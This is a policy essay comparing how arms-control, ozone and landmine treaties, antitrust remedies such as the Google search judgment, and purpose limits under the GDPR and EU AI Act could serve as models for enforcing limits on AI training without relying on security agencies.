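Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened airstrikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and international teams had shipped them out of the country by the middle of 2014, during a civil war. But the government kept part of its program hidden, and its forces went on using sarin and chlorine. Investigators from the OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate, attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force, and in 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights.

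After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors could visit sites that he had kept from them. By July 2025 they had visited four declared sites and five suspected ones. The OPCW's director-general had "no doubt" that the old government had continuously tried, and failed, to mislead them about the extent of its program (OPCW, 2025). In March 2026 the Security Council heard that Syria might have been obliged to declare at least two of the sites, and that conflict in the region had put further visits on hold (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026).

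The OPCW's inspectors had been saying since 2014 that Syria's declaration had gaps, but they could not force Assad to give them access, and Russia protected him in the Security Council. The one large success, the removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in 2013 and 2014, followed a military threat. Civilians did the inspecting and the removal, but it is hard to believe that Assad would have given up the chemicals just because they asked. The OPCW has also needed security agencies to protect it. In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught Russian officers trying to hack its computer network from a parked car.

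### Ozone-destroying gases

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out gases that destroy the ozone layer, put economic pressure on countries that stayed out. *Article 4*, the UN Environment Programme's text of the trade rules, required members to stop importing the main gases from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also had to discourage exports of the technology for making the gases and offer no new subsidies for such exports. A non-member could avoid the trade bans if it had submitted its data and the members found that it was obeying the limits. By 2009 every country in the UN had joined.

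These rules are export controls, but environment ministries and customs officers administer them. As with the chip controls in MIRI's draft, any country can avoid them by accepting the same limits as everyone else.

The protocol required all countries to stop producing CFC-11, which companies had used to make insulating foam, by 2010. Emissions rose, although scientists had expected them to decline slowly as the gas leaked out of old foam and refrigeration equipment. In May 2018 a team at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions in 2014 to 2016 had been 25% above the average for 2002 to 2012, according to Cooling Post's *China promises crackdown on CFC11*. The team suspected unreported production in East Asia.

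The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers still using the gas. Its *Illegal CFC-11 production* reports that the authorities responded by checking 19 foam companies. They found nothing at 12, detected CFC-11 at one and were still investigating the other six. According to Cooling Post, they also inspected 1,172 companies around the country, shut down two illegal production sites and seized 29.9 tons of CFC-11.

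The 2018 seizures came to less than half a percent of the extra CFC-11 that eastern China was emitting each year. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded the pollution, and researchers used weather data to trace its source. In May 2019 they reported that eastern China had been emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than in 2008 to 2012, which accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. University of Bristol's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China* names Shandong and Hebei as the main provinces. *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used* (Hou, 2019) reports that a center in China's environment ministry nevertheless called significant use of CFC-11 in the country "impossible".

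That summer the ministry sent 11 teams on another round of inspections. On an unannounced visit to one company, Minghe, inspectors found that it had bought and used 849.5 tons of CFC-11, more than 28 times what officials had seized the year before. A court sentenced its legal representative to ten months in prison and fined the company 700,000 yuan, about $99,000, according to China Daily.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, found that emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, in a single year, returning to roughly their level in 2008 to 2012. They think stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere is the likely cause. But the cheating had gone on for about five years before anyone reported it, and foam makers had probably put far more of the gas into insulation, where it will leak out for decades. In 2021, nobody had identified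 where the rest of the increase came from. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* points out that the stations used to trace the Chinese emissions did not cover much of Asia, Africa or South America.

The CFC-11 case is the best evidence that a treaty can work without security agencies. Scientists detected the breach, campaigners and other scientists traced it to China, and the country's environment ministry punished the companies responsible. All the measurements appeared in public journals, so China couldn't dismiss them as a rival's propaganda.

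### Landmines

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty grew out of a campaign by humanitarian and human rights groups. Members must report to the UN every year on their mine stocks and their progress in clearing mined land, but no inspectors check the reports. The campaign checks them through a network of researchers who collect public information. ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the network's annual volume, describes the network as the "de facto monitoring regime" but not a "formal inspection regime".

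This has accomplished a great deal. *Major Findings* (Landmine Monitor, 2025) reports that 94 countries have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and ICBL lists 31 that have finished clearing their land since 1999. The treaty also seems to have influenced countries that never joined. The United States did not join, but *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) notes that the country had stopped using mines the treaty bans, apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and had produced no new ones.

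Compliance has never been complete. Greece and Ukraine still have stocks of mines they should have destroyed by 2008 and 2010. According to Mine Action Review's *SRAAP Results of 2025 monitoring relating to survey and clearance* (2025), at least seven countries with mined land had not filed their 2024 reports by November 1, 2025, six months after the deadline. Tuvalu has owed its first report since 2012.

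The treaty has since lost members that had obeyed it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on December 27, 2025, Finland on January 10, 2026, and Poland on February 20. All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the treaty does not allow suspension, and the other members rejected the move. In December 2025 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, dropped most of the restrictions the United States had placed on itself.

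ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that three countries joined the land mine treaty during the latest reporting period and that it has 162 members. Mines and other leftover explosives caused 6,929 casualties in 2025, but half were in Myanmar and Syria, which are not members, so withdrawals from the treaty don't explain the rise.

Better inspections would not have kept the five countries in the treaty. They left openly, with the required six months' notice, because a dangerous neighbor had never accepted the ban. Members of an AI treaty that did not include a major power would face similar pressure to leave, and the pressure would be stronger if they thought that power was close to a decisive advantage.

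### Bender's objection to treaties

On her podcast in May 2026, Bender objected to comparing an AI treaty with nuclear treaties. She said nuclear treaties were "governments making promises to each other about government actions", whereas an AI treaty would have governments promise to regulate what private parties do. She also thinks the danger is imaginary, but she meant her objection to the comparison to hold "even if you live in their world" (Bender and Hanna's transcript).

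Her description fits the treaties in which Washington and Moscow agreed to reduce their arsenals, but not the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which international inspectors visit reactors owned by private utilities, as in Japan.

The chemical and ozone treaties are even clearer counterexamples, because much of what they do is control private industry. The chemical convention requires each member to use criminal law to make the treaty's prohibitions binding on people and companies. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* explains that companies and universities supply much of the information that the government sends to the OPCW. Private chemical companies such as DuPont produced most of the world's CFCs until governments required them to stop.

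Bender has a point about the weakness of such promises. Countries had reported almost no CFC production since 2006, while Chinese companies were making thousands of tonnes. A government can't keep a promise about private companies if it doesn't know what they are doing, or has little interest in finding out. This is a greater worry with AI, since the leading companies are far more powerful than a foam maker in Zhejiang, and governments want AI for their own armed forces.

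But the four treaties suggest that promises about a government's own conduct can be harder to enforce than promises about private companies. The worst breaches were the Soviet and Syrian weapons programs, which the governments ran themselves and concealed for more than a decade. Private companies committed the CFC-11 breach, and it shrank sharply within about a year of exposure because their government had little to lose by punishing them. An AI treaty may therefore be easier to enforce if private companies continue to do the development. That advantage would disappear if a government moved the work into a military laboratory or quietly protected a company breaking the rules on its behalf.

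### What an AI treaty would have to detect

The table compares what could give a violator away under each treaty. The last row assumes a ban on large training runs.

| Treaty | Forbidden activity | What can reveal it | A breach that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Making germs into weapons | Defectors, leaks, unusual outbreaks | Soviet program, about 17 years |
| Chemical weapons | Making or keeping chemical weapons | Samples, plant records, evidence from attacks | Syrian program, about 11 years |
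| Ozone | Making banned gases | Measurements of the atmosphere | CFC-11, about 5 years before exposure |
| Landmines | Using, making or keeping mines | Mines in the ground, casualties, state reports | Greek stockpile, since 2008 |
| AI training ban | Training above a limit | Chip sales, power use, company records, whistleblowers | No treaty yet |

The ozone treaty is the most encouraging model for people who distrust security agencies, but also the hardest to copy. CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere and stays there for about 50 years, so a scientist in Hawaii can detect cheating in China without anyone's permission. Training an AI model releases nothing comparable. A large data center uses a lot of power and gives off heat that a satellite can see, but an outsider can't tell from this whether its computers are training a model or streaming films.

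A chemical plant is a closer match for a declared data center. Both are legal, and in both inspectors can compare a company's records with what they find on site. But a chemist can identify sarin or its breakdown products from a sample, while an inspector can tell little from the numbers in a training run about what the finished model will do. The inspector could check how much computing the company had used if the records were accurate or the chips reliably counted it, which is why the chip monitoring in MIRI's draft matters so much.

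Small clusters are more like biological laboratories because they are cheap, easy to hide and useful for legitimate work, and their operators can copy the product and carry it away. Since algorithms keep improving, a training ban might at first face the chemical treaty's problems and later the biological treaty's.

Supporters of an AI ban also need much faster detection than any of the four treaties has achieved. The CFC-11 cheating did limited damage because it stopped, and Montzka and colleagues expect little further harm to the ozone layer if it doesn't resume. But a frontier training run takes a few months. If supporters of a ban are right that one run could produce an uncontrollable system, finding out five years later would be useless. Someone worried only about gradual harms, such as wasted electricity, could accept slower detection.

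Another advantage of the ozone treaty was that companies could sell substitutes. DuPont came to support a phaseout partly because it expected to profit from replacement chemicals, and the treaty's trade rules exempt technology for developing alternatives. Gebru's well-scoped systems would have to serve as the substitutes in AI. If small translation and transcription tools can do most of the useful work, as she believes, companies would lose less by obeying a ban and have less reason to cheat. If general models remain far more useful, as their commercial success suggests, the temptation to cheat will be much stronger than it was for foam makers, whose main gain from CFC-11 was a lower price.

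### Which of these treaties are securitized

The five questions from the comparison of enforcement powers give different answers for each treaty.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Ozone | Landmines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power? | In practice, national intelligence agencies | Civilian inspectors and national authorities | Environment ministries and customs | Governments report; campaigners check |
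| Firms or people? | Mostly foreign governments | Firms and governments | Firms | Governments and armed groups |
| What justifies it? | National security | Disarmament | Health and the environment | Protecting civilians |
| Can courts and the public review it? | Hardly at all | Courts often can; many findings are confidential | Courts can; scientists publish the measurements | The public can read most reports |
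| May officials reuse the information? | Under largely secret rules | Confidentiality rules limit it | Much of it is already public | Most of it is already public |

Monitoring of biological weapons is the most securitized, even though the treaty gives nobody the power to inspect. The ozone and landmine treaties are hardly securitized. The chemical treaty deals with weapons of mass destruction, yet inspecting a fertilizer plant under it is much like any other safety inspection.

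A civilian inspectorate like the OPCW offers AI-ethics critics a serious alternative to enforcement by security agencies. Khlaaf already wants independent experts to examine AI companies, and an international body could do the same at declared data centers. It would need technical staff, rules against copying trade secrets, and a duty to publish as much as it safely could.

Intelligence agencies would still look for secret sites, but the chemical convention has a way to limit their role. Any member that suspects another can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice. A spy agency may supply the tip, but civilian inspectors go to the site, check whether it was right, and report what they find. A critic could reasonably accept that arrangement for AI while opposing mass surveillance. Its main weakness is that no country has ever requested a challenge inspection, even of Syria, so nobody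 knows whether a government with something to hide would let inspectors in.

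## The reply from antitrust

Critics who distrust security agencies can point out that governments already coerce very large companies without involving those agencies. Antitrust law lets officials search a company's files, block its acquisitions, fine it and occasionally break it up. Judges can review these actions, and enforcement doesn't require monitoring the public.

The rest of the reply is about why AI is developing so fast. A few corporations control most of the chips, cloud computing, data and money that the largest models need. Investors keep paying for bigger models because they expect the winner to dominate the market. If the state removed that prospect, companies would have less reason to race, and a government might slow them down without a treaty or an intelligence service.

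The claim about coercion is mostly right, but the claim about speed is much more doubtful. Officials usually enforce antitrust law to help rivals compete, and competing in this market means building more AI.

### AI Now's program

*Artificial Power*, a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, contains the most detailed program of this kind. In it, the institute calls the dispute over AI "a fight about power, not progress". The institute thinks talk of technical bias or human extinction often seems remote from people's lives, and would rather campaign on electricity bills, wages set by algorithm and cuts to public services.

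Its policy proposals form a "zero-trust" agenda, a term from computer security, where a zero-trust network checks every user instead of assuming that insiders are safe. AI Now published the first version in 2023 with two other advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Accountable Tech. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws vigorously, to adopt simple prohibitions, and to make companies prove at every stage that their systems work and do no harm. The 2025 version is more specific. Among other things, it would

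- ban some uses outright, such as detecting emotions, denying health insurance claims and setting wages with surveillance data,
- keep foundation models, the large general models on which other products run, out of military, nuclear and power-grid systems until they pass traditional safety tests,
- require independent testing throughout a system's life,
- stop or slow the construction of large data centers until there are protections for residents and electricity customers, and
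- separate the businesses that make up the AI industry.

The last item would change the industry most. Under it, cloud companies could not make foundation models, and the largest technology companies would have to give up their cloud businesses. Chip designers could not invest in AI developers. Cloud providers could not favor some customers over similar ones, or use what they learn from hosting a customer to build a competing product.

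AI Now prefers prohibitions to audits partly because audits require a capable regulator and have often strengthened the leading companies. But its own agenda also depends on capable regulators, since the institute asks for technical staff at every agency that enforces the law against companies using AI. As of January 2025, it knew of only two federal agencies with such staff, and both have since lost many of them.

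The burden of proof could be the most restrictive part of the agenda. If Gebru is right that nobody can properly test a system without a defined purpose, no company could prove a general-purpose model safe, so none could sell one. AI Now does not go that far. It would test applications for particular uses, and it proposes no general ban on training. Only the data center measures would directly restrict the computing available for development.

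### How competition officials coerce a company

Merger review is the antitrust power most regularly used before any harm occurs. American companies planning a deal above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, usually 30 days. Officials can demand more documents, which prolongs the wait, and can sue to block the deal. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, a British chip designer, and the companies abandoned the deal two months later. But the AI Now Institute notes that smaller purchases escape review, citing OpenAI's purchase of Rockset and Nvidia's purchases of Deci AI and OctoAI. A large company can also fund a startup, or hire most of its staff, without formally buying it.

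Officials can also order companies to hand over documents and answer questions. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to five companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to find out how their partnerships worked. It published a staff report a year later. A company can challenge an order it thinks goes too far.

European Commission inspectors can enter a company's offices without warning, copy files from computers, question employees and seal rooms overnight. The Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million in 2008 over a broken seal. To search an executive's home, inspectors need permission from a national court. Courts sometimes rule against the inspectors. In 2023 the EU's highest court annulled the decisions ordering raids on several French supermarket groups because the Commission had not properly recorded the interviews that made it suspicious.

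The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the competition rules themselves. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising technology. American agencies generally can't fine a company in a civil monopoly case, but customers and competitors can sue for three times their losses.

A court can order a company to sell or separate part of its business, but rarely does. AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies and did so two years later. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* lists three recent failed attempts by American enforcers to break up major technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. In the latest of the three, a Virginia judge ordered Google to open up its advertising technology but refused to split the business.

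Antitrust is close to nuclear safety inspection on the five questions used earlier to compare enforcement powers. Civilian officials examine companies, they rarely act for national security reasons, and courts can overrule them. The public sees less of antitrust investigations than of nuclear inspections because the files contain trade secrets.

### The Google search case

Courts can also appoint outsiders to check that a company obeys a judgment. The Google search case shows how much work this takes. The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside the results.

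The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) summarizes the evidence. Google handled nearly 90% of American searches in 2020. By 2021 it was paying browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion a year under contracts that made it the default search engine. Exclusive contracts covered about half of all searches, which left rivals without enough data to improve. Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much user data as Google gathered in 13 months.

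Mehta announced the remedy in September 2025 and entered the final judgment in December. Google may still pay to be the default, but it may not demand exclusivity, and its partners must be free to change the default every year. Google must also give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some data from its search index, share some data about what users search for and click on, and supply search results and advertisements for five years. In the first year, a competitor may use Google's results for up to 40% of its searches. Mehta refused to ban the payments altogether or to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

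A technical committee of five experts will help enforce all this for six years. Google pays for the committee, whose members cannot have worked recently for Google or its rivals. PYMNTS reports that the members can examine Google's source code and algorithms under confidentiality rules. The idea comes from the government's case against Microsoft, which ended in a 2002 judgment that a court later extended to 2011. Microsoft's committee worked on the company's premises, interviewed its employees and read its source code. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses that case to argue for continuing oversight of Google. The paper's contributors include an employee of the search company DuckDuckGo, which would benefit from strict enforcement, but the Microsoft precedent is hard to dismiss.

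Setting up the new committee has been slow. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) describes months of contract negotiations before the first three members could start work in earnest on March 30. On April 27 the members demanded documents about how Google supplies search results to other companies, and Google sent a first batch four days later. The government interviewed and rejected Google's first choice of internal compliance officer before approving another. It expected rivals to begin receiving data in late fall 2026 at the earliest, six years after it sued.

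Google has been able to contest the process at each step. In May it asked to see all the material from outsiders that the committee considered in making a recommendation. Mehta mostly refused in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) because he feared that other companies would stop talking to the committee. But Google will see the reasons for each recommendation and much of the evidence behind it, and it can object in court. People whose phone records the National Security Agency collected in bulk had no comparable chance to object.

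Google has appealed the whole ruling. The government is asking only for the payment ban in its cross-appeal, so a sale of Chrome is no longer at issue. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026.

Antitrust therefore needs a good deal of monitoring, and weaker supervision would probably not work. Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* welcomes the committee because Google used the considerable discretion it had under the EU's Digital Markets Act to undermine similar measures. A critic who supports the American remedy supports letting outside experts read a company's code and confidential papers for six years. She can still oppose security agencies, but she can't object to enforcement of an AI limit merely because it would be continuous or intrusive.

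The remedy also complicates the claim that antitrust leaves the public alone. Google built its advantage partly by recording what people search for, and it must now share some of those records with other companies. Before it does, the government and the committee must decide how to protect privacy, and the committee will audit the recipients, but more companies will still hold the data.

Antitrust also overlaps somewhat with national security. A competitor qualifies for the data only if it poses no risk to U.S. security. In 2025 the AI Now Institute reported that Google was preparing to argue that breaking it up would harm national security. Companies can thus use security arguments to resist the kind of enforcement the critics prefer.

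### Would breaking up the companies slow AI down?

In the Google case, the government wants stronger antitrust enforcement partly so that AI companies can grow. Mehta extended the remedy to makers of generative AI because their products might threaten Google's dominance in search. He did not want Google to use "the same anticompetitive playbook" against them. In its October brief, the U.S. Department of Justice argues that the payment ban is urgent because "a competitive window may close" if Google can use its monopoly profits to suppress these products.

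A sale of Chrome might have helped OpenAI directly. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, testified in April 2025 that OpenAI would be interested in buying the browser. Mehta chose a more restrained remedy. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* explains that competitors may not train language models on the search results Google supplies, but they can use those results to serve customers while training models on other data.

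Economists have found that competition can either encourage or discourage innovation. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared British industries between 1973 and 1994 and found that innovation, measured by patents, was highest at intermediate levels of competition. They argue that companies close to their rivals innovate to get ahead, while a company far behind may give up because competition would reduce the profit from catching up. The leading AI companies are closely matched, so on this theory more competition would probably make them work faster.

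The AT&T case supports that prediction, with an important qualification. Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022) that the breakup raised American inventors' total patenting in telecommunications by 19%. Companies unconnected with AT&T accounted for the increase, while AT&T's successors patented less than before. A breakup of the largest AI companies might similarly reduce their research while encouraging research elsewhere.

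More competitors could also mean less caution. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe a race to build powerful AI in which each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's s. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.6 and takes every precaution (s = 1), so it scores 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. A weaker team with a capability of 0.3 and a safety level of 0.5 scores −0.2 and wins, with a 50% chance of disaster.

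Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that adding competing teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Their model leaves out regulators, lawsuits and customers who refuse to buy unsafe products, all of which AI Now would strengthen. Their finding is therefore a reason to worry about antitrust on its own, but a weaker objection to the whole zero-trust agenda.

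Large models, however, are expensive. The biggest technology companies can pay for AI out of profits from search, advertising, software and cloud computing. They also invest in independent developers, which spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. If a government ended these arrangements, developers would have to persuade outside investors to fund each large training run, and some runs would probably not happen.

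The effect depends heavily on the measure. The estimates below follow from who would gain or lose money and access under each one.

| Measure | Money for the largest training runs | Number of serious competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid cloud companies to invest in AI developers | Less, unless other investors replace it | Perhaps fewer at first |
| Separate cloud businesses from model development | Less for laboratories inside cloud companies | About the same |
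| Make cloud companies treat similar customers alike | Little change | More |
| Give rivals Google's search data | Little change | More |

American enforcers have failed to obtain the measures most likely to slow AI. According to the AI Now Institute, the Justice Department first proposed to stop Google from investing in competing AI companies, but later revised the proposal. In its 2025 remedies ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused even to make Google report its investments. As courts now apply it, antitrust is therefore more likely to add AI competitors than to cut off their funding. AI Now's full program might instead reduce their funding for a while, but investors with no cloud business could replace some of the lost money, and better algorithms make a given level of capability cheaper to reach.

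Antitrust law could even hinder a voluntary slowdown. If the leading developers agreed to stop training larger models, officials might treat the agreement as a cartel restricting output. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined this tension under EU law in *AI & Antitrust* (2021) and suggested ways for companies to cooperate on safety with less legal risk. A critic can fairly reply that she never wanted the companies to set their own limits, and that a law ordering all of them to stop requires no agreement between them.

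### What antitrust leaves out

Antitrust law forbids certain ways of gaining or keeping market power, regardless of what the product can do. A company that trained a dangerous model without excluding competitors or making an unlawful deal would not violate it. The nonprofits that sued in November 2026 to halt frontier AI relied instead on California's law against unfair business practices.

Judges also keep remedies closely related to the violation. Enforcers asked Mehta, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, to give website publishers more choice over how Google uses their content, which is close to what many AI-ethics critics want. He refused because the measure "bears no relationship to Google's unlawful acts". A judge who refused publishers that choice in a search case would be very unlikely to forbid Google to train its next model.

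Antitrust litigation is also slow. ChatGPT appeared two years after the government sued Google and almost two years before Mehta ruled on whether Google had broken the law. Merger review is quicker, but a company can build a larger model without buying another company. AI Now's proposed prohibitions would apply in advance, but legislatures would first have to pass most of them.

Antitrust law covers foreign companies better than it seems to. The European Commission has fined Google, and American courts can hear cases against foreign companies whose conduct harms competition in the United States. Enforcement works because these companies have customers or property within the government's reach. A Chinese laboratory that trained a model at home and released it free of charge would have little to lose, and one working secretly for its own government would have even less.

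In 2025, the AI Now Institute conceded part of this, saying that the current cases against Google and Meta were "not designed to strike at the root of power facing the AI industry". It doubted that the Trump administration would try to weaken that power, whatever the courts decided. President Trump had also removed Democratic members of the FTC, which raises a separate question about who would enforce antitrust law.

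The best answer open to the critics is that no binding limit will pass while the companies are rich enough to defeat it, so breaking them up has to come first. AI Now cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told Congress that regulation was essential and within 15 months was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision. Smaller companies would have less money for lobbying and less power to threaten a government with lost investment. This is a good argument for weakening the companies even if doing so adds some competitors in the meantime.

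But a more fragmented industry would be harder to police. Thirty medium-sized developers would need many more inspectors than three large ones, and they could lobby together through a trade association. A critic who expects to want a ban later should therefore prefer measures that cut off money and computing to measures that increase the number of developers. AI Now's agenda contains both kinds of measure and does not rank them by their effect on the pace of AI development.

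The critics can also adopt the technical committee without relying on antitrust law to restrict AI training. A legislature could forbid certain kinds of training and let a court appoint engineers to read the companies' code, demand their records and hear complaints from their competitors. The government could approve each company's compliance officer, as it did at Google, and the company could challenge the engineers' findings in court. This would not require an intelligence agency, but it would cover only developers that an American court can supervise.

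## The reply from purpose limits

The critics' other main reply is that the law should restrict what companies may build AI to do and what their customers may use it for, which antitrust law does little to regulate. AI Now, for example, demands outright bans on uses such as emotion detection. Officials would enforce these rules by inspecting products and the firms that make them, so they would not need to track chips around the world or find out what every data center is computing.

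A purpose limit restricts data or a model to stated purposes, or forbids certain purposes altogether. The European Union has written both types into law, and American officials have made companies destroy models built with wrongly obtained data. Purpose limits suit products with a definite job, but they are much harder to apply to general-purpose models, the ones opponents of AGI most want to stop.

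### Purpose limitation for data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, governs how organizations handle information about identifiable people. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) divides Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR into two duties. Purpose specification requires organizations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". Compatible use bars them from later processing the data in ways incompatible with those purposes.

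A pharmacy that collects addresses to deliver medicine therefore can't simply sell them to a life insurer. It may use them for a new purpose if that purpose is close enough to the old one, if its customers consent, or if it has another legal ground, such as scientific research. The idea is older than the GDPR. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) find a similar rule in the Fair Information Practice Principles, which an American government committee wrote in 1973.

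Machine learning fits this rule badly because it is used to find patterns that nobody anticipated. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that big data enthusiasts wanted to abolish purpose limitation for that reason, but the EU kept it. Companies also rarely collect data to train models. Funta and Kohlenz observe in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies more often take data they already hold and reuse it for advertising or customer profiling.

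The rule is weak in practice. The company itself judges whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one, and it can skip that judgment if people consent. The largest gap is that the GDPR does not cover anonymous data. Once a hospital has removed everything that could identify its patients, it can pass their records to anyone for any purpose. A model that contains no personal data can be passed on just as freely.

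### Extending the limit to models

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier want to close this gap. They imagine researchers at a university hospital who ask psychiatric patients for voice recordings and medical records. The patients agree because they hope to improve treatment. The researchers anonymize the data and train a model that can detect depression or anxiety from a person's speech.

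An insurance company then buys the model and runs it on people who call to apply for a policy. The GDPR does apply when the insurer analyzes a particular caller, but a caller who refuses consent may not get insured. The insurer could instead obtain the anonymized recordings and train its own model. The example resembles real cases. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that UK Biobank, a large medical research project, shared anonymized data with insurance companies, and heise online's *AI models* describes a company whose software is meant to recognize depressed job applicants by their voices.

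Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules. A developer could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which someone collected the training data. And before training on a dataset, a developer would have to prove what those purposes were and keep to them, even if the data was anonymous. In practice, a developer would go through these steps:

1. Trace the training data back to its original purpose and check that the model's purpose matches.
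2. Assess what else people could do with the model, including uses the developer doesn't intend.
3. Register the model in a public database if any of those uses is high-risk.
4. Before releasing a registered model for anyone to download, wait for the supervising authority's permission.

The authority could refuse permission and require "hosted access" instead. The model would then stay on the developer's computers, and outsiders could send it questions but not copy it. Anyone who later received the model would have to respect its original purpose. The hospital could share its model with another hospital, but not with the insurer.

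The proposal protects the callers as well as the patients. A model that can diagnose anyone from a recording gives its owner power over people who never contributed any data, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier conclude that the law should control who may possess such a model, not just how they use it. This is a bigger step than it looks, because a rule about possession applies before anyone has done any harm. Officials would also need a way to learn who has the model, and registration would identify only the honest developers.

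The proposal works best when the collector recorded why they gathered the data, as the hospital did on its consent forms. No such record exists for most of the text that companies scrape from the web. Millions of people wrote it for their own reasons, hardly any of them to train a chatbot. A strict reading of the first rule would forbid nearly every large language model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier don't go that far; they expect developers of exceptionally large models to register them.

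### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI by its use. Article 5 originally banned eight practices. Nobody may sell or use AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause significant harm, exploits vulnerable groups such as children, or scores people on their social behavior in ways that lead to them being treated badly. The article also bans predicting crimes purely from someone's profile, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, reading emotions at work or school, and inferring traits such as race or political opinions from biometric data. Police may not use live face recognition in public, except in serious cases such as looking for a missing child.

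A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. But it exempts AI that serves only military, defense or national-security purposes, so it does little for a critic who mainly fears what intelligence agencies will do with AI.

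In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more bans, one on AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

General-purpose image generators can produce such pictures even though nobody designed them to. The European Union addressed this by forbidding the sale of two kinds of system: those intended to produce the material, and those that foreseeably and repeatably produce it because the seller has not taken reasonable precautions. Precautions might include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse requests for the material, and filtering its output. According to the regulation's preamble, companies may still develop the technical capability.

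So a legislature can apply a purpose limit to a product that has no single purpose, but it first has to name the harm. This ban required agreement on what counts as a realistic depiction, consent and an intimate part of the body. Lawmakers would have to do similar work for each new danger, and they might not think of the worst ones in time.

### Inspectors, source code and computing power

National market surveillance authorities, similar to the bodies that already check toys and electrical goods, enforce most of the AI Act. EU product law lets them demand documents, visit a company's premises without warning, buy samples under a false identity and take a product off the market. For high-risk AI systems, those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, the AI Act also gives them full access to documentation and training data where their work requires it. They can demand source code only if they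 need it to judge whether the system complies and other checks have proved insufficient.

The Digital Omnibus moved some of this work to the European Commission's AI Office. The office now supervises most products that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and it can request information, inspect sites and impose fines. The European Union also requires officials to get a company's consent before they use information obtained while enforcing its law on online platforms to enforce the AI Act, or vice versa. This purpose limit on the regulator is an unusually direct safeguard against function creep.

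On the five questions about enforcement powers, these inspections resemble those at a nuclear plant. Civilian officials examine companies, the main justification is safety and rights, and courts can review the officials' decisions. Critics who want strong regulation without security agencies can reasonably cite this system as an example.

European supervision of AI may not be strong yet. In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, Risse reports concerns that national authorities will lack the expertise and money to supervise sophisticated systems. He also notes that American and Chinese companies build most frontier models outside Europe, so European regulators do not fully control the technology they supervise.

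The EU's AI Act regulates some AI by purpose, but it has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code.

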